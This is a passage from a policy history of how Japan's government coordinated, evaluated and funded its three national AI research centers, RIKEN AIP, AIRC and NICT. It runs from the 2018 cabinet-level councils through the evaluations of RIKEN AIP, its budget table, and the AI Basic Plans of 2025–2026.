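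This is a persuasive argument against the Council, which had less authority than AMED and no research budget of its own, so there was little reason to expect it to do better. But Izumi's example is an equal problem for those who wanted a merger. In 2015 CSTI had asked for RIKEN's center and AIRC to operate as one unit, and AMED's example suggests that ministries can put their work in one institution and still keep it separate.

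How much it suggests depends on why AMED disappointed Izumi, which he did not explain. He said the budgets were pooled "in principle", but the Japanese word he used, *tatemae*, often implies that the practice is different. If each ministry still treated its share as its own, AMED was only a partial merger, and a complete one might have worked. A lack of flexible money was probably not the only problem. AMED's *First Allocation of Coordination Funds for Medical Research in Fiscal 2018* (2018) reports extra sums for its projects, from several hundred million to more than two billion yen each, partly for databases of medical images suitable for AI.

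AMED also differs from RIKEN and AIST because it pays for research that others carry out, while they employ the researchers. One director in charge of both AI centers could have moved people between teams or closed one of two similar projects. We can't learn much from AMED's experience about how well that would have worked.

Izumi cited no evaluation to support his opinion of AMED. He knew the agency well because he had been responsible for health policy, but he was also arguing for a stronger center of government, in which he was about to have a leading role.

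### Coordination moves up to the cabinet

Izumi thought CSTI was too weak, both in its standing within the government and in its staff. The government had already begun to address this on 30 January, when CSTI set up a meeting of ministers to coordinate innovation strategy. Its chair was the chief cabinet secretary, the prime minister's main deputy in dealing with the ministries. On 15 June the cabinet adopted the Integrated Innovation Strategy, which called for far more AI training and less reliance on doing all research in-house. Izumi said the ministers had drawn it up under the chief cabinet secretary's control so that the ministries would cooperate in earnest.

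He also announced a headquarters that would cut across the government's six existing ones for science, IT, health, space, the oceans and intellectual property. Prime Minister Abe created it on 25 July as the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The chief cabinet secretary, Yoshihide Suga, chaired it, and all the other ministers were members. Izumi headed its secretariat, which could form task forces on subjects such as AI. CSTI's slides gave its aim as "overall optimization", which Kyuma had found missing in February.

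This arrangement left the three centers separate and brought together ministers rather than agency heads. Unlike Anzai, Suga could press two ministers to settle a dispute. But the ministers had little time for details. Their first meeting, on 27 July, lasted twelve minutes, and their second, on 28 September, lasted eighteen. Izumi's staff would have to make any comparison between RIKEN and AIST projects.

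The Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy (Draft)*, prepared for the September meeting, called for that kind of comparison. It proposed an urgent inventory of existing AI research at the national institutes, in the ministries and under SIP and PRISM, followed by a redistribution of resources. In June 2016 CSTI's reviewers had asked who would identify duplicated topics, and the ministries had not named anyone. The draft also proposed a command post for AI strategy under the new ministerial council, although the existing Council was supposed to have filled that role for more than two years. By March 2019 Anzai was attending the ministers' meetings as chair of a panel of AI experts, and in June the ministers adopted *AI Strategy 2019* (2019).

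## The three centers in national strategies and evaluations, 2019–2026

The ministers who took over AI policy in 2018 kept the three centers separate. Their *AI Strategy 2019*, which the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council adopted on 11 June 2019, named RIKEN AIP, AIRC and NICT's laboratories as Japan's core AI centers and set out plans for a national research network around them.

The ministers also admitted that Japanese AI research was fragmented, with basic, general-purpose and applied research each having developed independently. They wrote that the core centers were excellent in certain kinds of basic research and other public institutes were good at applying research in their own fields, but there had been "few crossover activities between them." This seems to be mainly a criticism of the gap between the three centers and institutes like Yamato's, which had wanted to use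 the centers' programs in 2018. The ministers did not accuse RIKEN AIP and AIRC of duplicating each other's work.

The ministers described the centers' roles much as the Council had in 2017, with RIKEN AIP working on theory, AIRC on practical use, and NICT on language and the brain. But they also wrote that RIKEN AIP took its theoretical work all the way to practical use, and they expected all three centers to get results into use quickly. The division of roles between RIKEN AIP and AIRC was, if anything, less clear than before.

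The ministers moved the job of steering the centers from the Council to the panel of AI experts that Anzai chaired. Under the panel, the centers were to bring their research goals, organization and content into line with the strategy in fiscal 2019. In fiscal 2020 they were to strengthen their management, partly by forming teams and hiring people for the strategy's research topics. These requirements were more demanding than the Council's 2017 note. But the ministers made CSTI and the three ministries jointly responsible and did not specify who would have the final say if two centers' plans covered the same topic.

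The network began in December 2019 as the AI Japan R&D Network. The ministers wanted it to include universities, the funding agencies JST and NEDO, and institutes such as those for farming and public works. Members would discuss their research, set up joint projects, arrange for staff to move between institutions and support young researchers. These activities could help with the lack of crossover, and the network gave outside institutes somewhere to ask for help.

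AIST's special role in the network was to run an office for cooperation with industry and to handle "coordination of the direction of AI research for each organization." The ministers made only METI responsible for this coordination, and METI had no authority over RIKEN or NICT. So although the wording, taken literally, would have let AIST guide the other two institutes, it could presumably only suggest a direction and hope that they agreed. Anzai had been in roughly the same position when he chaired the Council.

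### MEXT evaluates RIKEN AIP

MEXT's information committee evaluated RIKEN AIP's work in 2020. Six of the committee's 22 members, including Naonori Ueda, a deputy director of the center, recused themselves because of conflicts of interest. According to papers published by the Cabinet Office (2022), the acting chair visited the center in January 2020 and members attended a briefing in February. They heard a presentation from the center in May and settled their findings in writing in June.

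In its interim evaluation of July 2020, the committee rated RIKEN AIP highly on necessity, effectiveness and efficiency, and recommended that the project continue. By January 2020 Sugiyama had 53 principal investigators and 110 full-time researchers, and he had used 34 part-time principal investigators to extend the center to universities around the country. The committee liked this arrangement because it gave the center a national presence on a limited budget. It also praised work on learning from incomplete data and a mathematical proof of why deep learning is effective, both the kind of basic research that the 2017 strategy had assigned to the center.

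Some of the other results they praised were closer to medical imaging, which the 2017 strategy had apparently assigned to AIST. By 2020 RIKEN AIP had a program that found features of cancer in tissue images that no doctor had labeled. It had also worked with companies to develop a program that detected fetal heart abnormalities from ultrasound. In January 2022 RIKEN AIP and Nippon Medical School announced a way to identify aggressive prostate cancer by ultrasound, according to papers for a CSTI working group (Cabinet Office, 2022).

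AIRC had been writing software for breast ultrasound and tissue samples since at least 2017. Its work did not necessarily duplicate RIKEN AIP's, because the two centers worked on different organs and learning from unlabeled images is a basic problem that suits RIKEN AIP well. But both now had experience with ultrasound, and a comparison could have shown whether one center's methods would work on the other's images. The committee counted the RIKEN projects as successes and did not compare them with AIRC's.

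The committee wanted the center to clarify its vision and urgently draw up a new strategy for starting research trends. In 2016, CSTI had already complained that the center lacked a research strategy. The committee also wanted the center's groups to work together more, a point that foreign and Japanese reviewers had made in a separate evaluation in May 2019. It doubted that counting papers was a good way to judge such a fast-moving field, but left future evaluators to find better measures.

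The committee reported little about cooperation with AIST and NICT. It noted that RIKEN AIP was working with the other two centers to build the national network and had begun to share results with its members. It did not name a joint research project among the three centers and stated that it was looking only at RIKEN AIP. It recommended working more with other institutes, without naming AIRC or NICT.

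### CSTI accepts MEXT's answer

In March 2022, CSTI reviewed the project again, this time checking MEXT's evaluation of the research rather than the research itself. The draft of CSTI's *Interim Evaluation of the AIP Project* (2022), prepared for the council's approval, found MEXT's procedure sound and its criteria appropriate. Its one reservation was that it was somewhat unclear whether the committee had applied each criterion objectively.

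CSTI also revisited demands it had made before the project began. One was that MEXT share a vision and roadmap with MIC and METI and clarify the division of roles, powers and responsibilities. MEXT replied by quoting a paragraph from its own evaluation, in which the committee had written that AI Strategy 2019 made RIKEN AIP one of the core centers, and that it was building the network with AIRC and NICT. When CSTI asked how MEXT would improve its links with other ministries, MEXT quoted the same paragraph again.

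The paragraph covers RIKEN AIP's role but not powers or responsibilities. CSTI had rejected a vague answer to much the same question in 2016, but in 2022 it recorded that MEXT had responded to its demands and that MEXT's committee had confirmed this. CSTI may have stopped expecting a better answer, or it may have thought the matter fell outside a review of evaluation methods, although it had included the question.

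MEXT could show more progress on some other demands. In October 2019, RIKEN AIP had presented a roadmap to 2025 at the first meeting of the AI Steering Committee, another body run by the Cabinet Office. It was working with the health ministry under PRISM to search for drug targets using AI, and with the weather agency on forecasting. MEXT added that the ministries now shared their research goals through *AI Strategy 2021*. These links cross ministries, but they mostly connect RIKEN AIP with agencies that use AI, and they are little evidence of how it divided its research with AIRC and NICT.

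The Cabinet Office's papers for the CSTI working group meeting on 7 February 2022 covered both MEXT's AI programme and a METI programme, run by NEDO, to develop chips and new kinds of computer for AI. CSTI therefore had a chance to compare the two. NEDO's evaluators had judged management, results and the prospects for commercial use, while MEXT's had used their three broader criteria. CSTI checked each programme against its own ministry's standards, which was fair to each but would not have revealed an overlap between them. The papers also left out some of MEXT's spending, because JST evaluates its grants under the AIP Project separately.

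### What RIKEN AIP cost

MEXT and CSTI used the same budget figures, though one gave them in millions of yen and the other in hundreds of millions. These figures cover only the center, not JST's grants. MEXT's information committee gave higher totals for some years in its January 2023 programme review because it included money from supplementary budgets and PRISM.

| Fiscal year | Original budget, billion yen | Total in the 2023 review, billion yen |
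|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.45 | not listed |
| 2017 | 2.95 | not listed |
| 2018 | 3.05 | 3.52 |
| 2019 | 3.05 | 3.06 |
| 2020 | 3.25 | 3.26 |
| 2021 | 3.25 | 3.58 |
| 2022 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 2023 (request) | 3.80 | 3.80 |

The figure of about 3.5 billion yen for 2018 therefore probably includes money that MEXT added to the original budget. In fiscal 2021, the center spent 3.48 billion yen: 1.52 billion on staff, 0.28 billion on equipment, and 1.68 billion on rent, services, outside software work and similar items. RIKEN had to carry some money over to the next year because a worldwide chip shortage delayed its computer systems.

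RIKEN AIP's original budgets for the first six years total 17 billion yen. Neither evaluation compared this with the cost of AIRC or NICT's laboratories. Officials could now follow RIKEN AIP's spending quite closely, but still could not tell from these documents how much Japan was spending on its three separate attempts at learning from small data.

### Pressure for practical use

The 2023 programme review used four measures of progress. By the end of fiscal 2021, researchers at RIKEN AIP had won 29 prizes at leading international meetings, compared with an expected 26. They had produced two new basic technologies, one more than MEXT had planned. Three results had reached real-world trials, as planned, but 74 institutions had joined the center in joint research, fewer than the 100 MEXT had expected. None of the four measures separately counts work with AIRC or NICT.

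An outside reviewer, however, wrote that the project was more than five years old and ought to be building up a record of practical use. The reviewer found that MEXT had described the research well enough, but not what companies had done with it or how much difference it had made, and concluded that the project had achieved something, but not enough. MEXT's internal review team agreed that the ministry should improve its account of practical use, and MEXT promised to revise its targets. The ministry was already aiming for ten practical trials by March 2026.

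The criticism was reasonable, since the project had promised practical results from the start, but it pushed RIKEN AIP toward the job that the 2017 strategy had given AIST. If MEXT judges its center partly by the number of trials, Sugiyama has good reason to run them himself, even where AIRC could do so more easily. A reviewer looking at both centers might have counted AIST's use of a RIKEN method as a success for the whole arrangement, but MEXT's measures did not explicitly count it.

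RIKEN AIP was already working closely with industry, having opened joint centers with NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu in April 2017. The NEC center works on accurate learning from small amounts of data, and the Toshiba center on AI for factories and infrastructure. NEC had opened a joint laboratory at AIST a year before its center at AIP. A large company can find uses for both AIP and AIST, and officials' division of labor between them does not seem to have mattered much to NEC.

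On the review's standard form, each ministry must also state whether it has divided roles appropriately with related programmes elsewhere in government. MEXT marked this as satisfactory and listed only one related programme, PRISM, through which it worked with the health ministry. It did not mention AIRC or NICT's laboratories there, although elsewhere on the form it cited *AI Strategy 2022* as a basis for the project and described the cooperation among the three ministries as a strength.

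### The AI Basic Plan and the new headquarters

The steering bodies changed again as generative AI became the government's main concern. In May 2023 the government created the AI Strategy Council, a group of outside experts separate from the similarly named Council of 2016. A 2025 law then required a national AI plan and put a new AI Strategy Headquarters in charge of it. The prime minister heads the Headquarters, all the other ministers are members, and a council of ministries and a panel of experts work under it.

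Unlike the Council of 2016, the headquarters has the authority to settle disputes between ministries. It is also supposed to track progress against benchmarks and, for the time being, revise the plan every year. It probably has no more time for individual research projects than the ministers had in 2018. The minutes of its third meeting, on 19 December 2025, show that it approved the first plan without changes in a session scheduled for ten minutes. The cabinet adopted the plan four days later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025).

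The first AI Basic Plan does not mention RIKEN AIP, AIRC or NICT. The government assigned nearly all the measures to ministries and named few institutions of any kind, so the omission does not show whether it approved of the arrangement. In the plan, it also wrote that Japan was falling further behind in AI each year, even behind countries with smaller economies, but it blamed low investment and slow adoption rather than the division of research among ministries.

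One of its arguments is that basic research and practical use lie close together in AI, so people should use AI first and then build new AI to solve the problems they find. Tsujii had argued something similar in 2018, when he said AIRC should find its next research problems through its applications. If the government is right, there is little reason to separate RIKEN AIP from AIRC by stage of research.

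The plan also shows how the ministries share the work on large language models and other foundation models, which developers can adapt to many different tasks:

| Work | Ministries and agencies named in the plan |
|---|---|
| More capable models, including models for images and sound | Cabinet Office (lead), MIC, MEXT, METI |
| Models suited to Japanese culture, and better Japanese data | Cabinet Office (lead), Digital Agency, MIC, MEXT, METI |
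| Energy-efficient foundation models | METI |
| Data centers, computing power and networks | MIC (lead), MEXT, METI, environment ministry |
| A successor to the Fugaku supercomputer | MEXT |
| Facilities for testing models | Cabinet Office (lead), MIC, MEXT, METI |

All three ministries help develop models and supply the computers for them, whereas in 2017 the Council had picked one machine, AIST's ABCI, for the centers to share. The plan does not set out which ministry should build which model. The main change is that the Cabinet Office, which runs none of the three centers, now leads much of the joint work.

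The old division by subject is still visible in places. At the December meeting, the internal affairs minister, Hayashi, warned against relying too much on foreign generative AI. He said his ministry's tasks included preparing Japanese text for training models and developing ways to evaluate whether AI is trustworthy. The text work suits NICT well, since it had been collecting Japanese web pages and translations for years. MEXT is responsible for the successor to Fugaku, RIKEN's supercomputer.

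Responsibility for AI safety is less evenly spread. The government wants to strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models, and planned to double its staff immediately, using Britain's institute of more than 200 people as a benchmark. Under the plan, the Cabinet Office leads this work with METI as its partner. A mid-2026 draft of the second plan adds MIC. Neither version names MEXT, although both allow other ministries to join. RIKEN AIP had expanded its research on reliable AI after the 2019 strategy, and MEXT's evaluators had praised it for that.

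### The end of the AIP Project

When the government began revising the Basic Plan in 2026, it concentrated on investment, regulatory reform, training and data, the subjects Prime Minister Takaichi had asked for a roadmap to cover. A Cabinet Office discussion paper from April lists these subjects, along with human abilities in an age of AI and the AI Safety Institute, but not the organization of the national research centers.

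The draft that followed favors two kinds of AI: AI built for particular industries or public services, and "physical AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles. The government expects public and private investment of 23.1 trillion yen in the first and 10.5 trillion yen in the second by fiscal 2040. A center with about 3 billion yen a year is a small part of this program, which may be partly why the overlaps among the three centers no longer receive much attention.

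The draft does suggest a somewhat clearer division among the ministries. METI would develop a foundation model for robots and other machines, while MEXT would lead the use of AI in scientific research. The METI official had proposed a similar split in June 2016, with his ministry's platform serving industry and RIKEN AIP's serving scientists. But the draft also gives METI a part in AI for science, which the first plan had left to MEXT alone.

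The government also wants a new team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate the ministries, but the team's task is to reform rules and speed up the use of AI and digital technology. In slides from July 2026, the Cabinet Office called for a review of what each ministry was doing to spread AI through society. Neither proposal includes a comparison of research at RIKEN, AIST and NICT.

MEXT had planned to end the AIP Project in March 2026. The ministry's information committee was to carry out the final evaluation later that year, and the committee's parent body was to approve it, as in 2020. The research measures in the draft second plan include neither the AIP Project nor a named successor.
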